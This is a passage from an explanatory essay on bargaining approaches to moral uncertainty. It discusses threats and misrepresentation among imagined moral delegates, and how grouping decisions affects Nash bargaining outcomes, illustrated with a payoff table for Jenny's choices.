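Since the delegates are imaginary, the person can rule this out. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know the real voting rule, and suggest that a similar stipulation could stop delegates from misrepresenting their preferences. In the model of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the delegates can't choose the fallback, so they have nothing to threaten with. Under the Moral Marketplace Theory, each theory's share goes to what that theory actually recommends. Funding contraception may be terrible according to Jane's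 other theory, but it isn't a threat, because the money would go to contraception anyway.

A badly chosen fallback can still have the same effect as a threat. Although nobody made a threat in the rat study, it put the theory that gives weight to rats' welfare at a disadvantage, just as Bob's plan to harass customers did to Alice.

Lying is also less of a problem for the delegates than for the person who imagines them. Alice already knows what her theories recommend, but she has to decide how to describe their attitudes to risk. If she wants to give less to health, she can describe the health theory as cautious, which cuts its share to 43 or 50 per cent under the first two fallbacks but makes no difference under the fourth.

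### One decision or many?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection is about how to group decisions. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
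| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both choices together, each gets its way on the choice where it has more at stake, and both get 9. If they bargain over each choice separately, Nash's solution is a coin toss both times, and each theory's expected payoff is 0. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem when the issues are independent, because the best choice on each issue is also part of the best combination.

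Bargaining once over everything Jenny will ever do would solve the problem, but nobody can work out such a bargain. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament. They admit that separate decisions can form a sequence that is worse than another according to every theory.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the theories should bargain over whatever plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both choices at once, so she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk. This gives a sensible answer here, but it makes the right action depend on how far ahead someone can plan. It also doesn't help if she learns of the second choice only after she has made the first.

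In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the comparison an open question. The case for bargaining is strongest when someone like Alice has a budget to divide and no credible exchange rate between her theories. It is much weaker when she faces a long series of choices, because bargaining over each one separately could lose most of what a single bargain over all of them would have given the theories.
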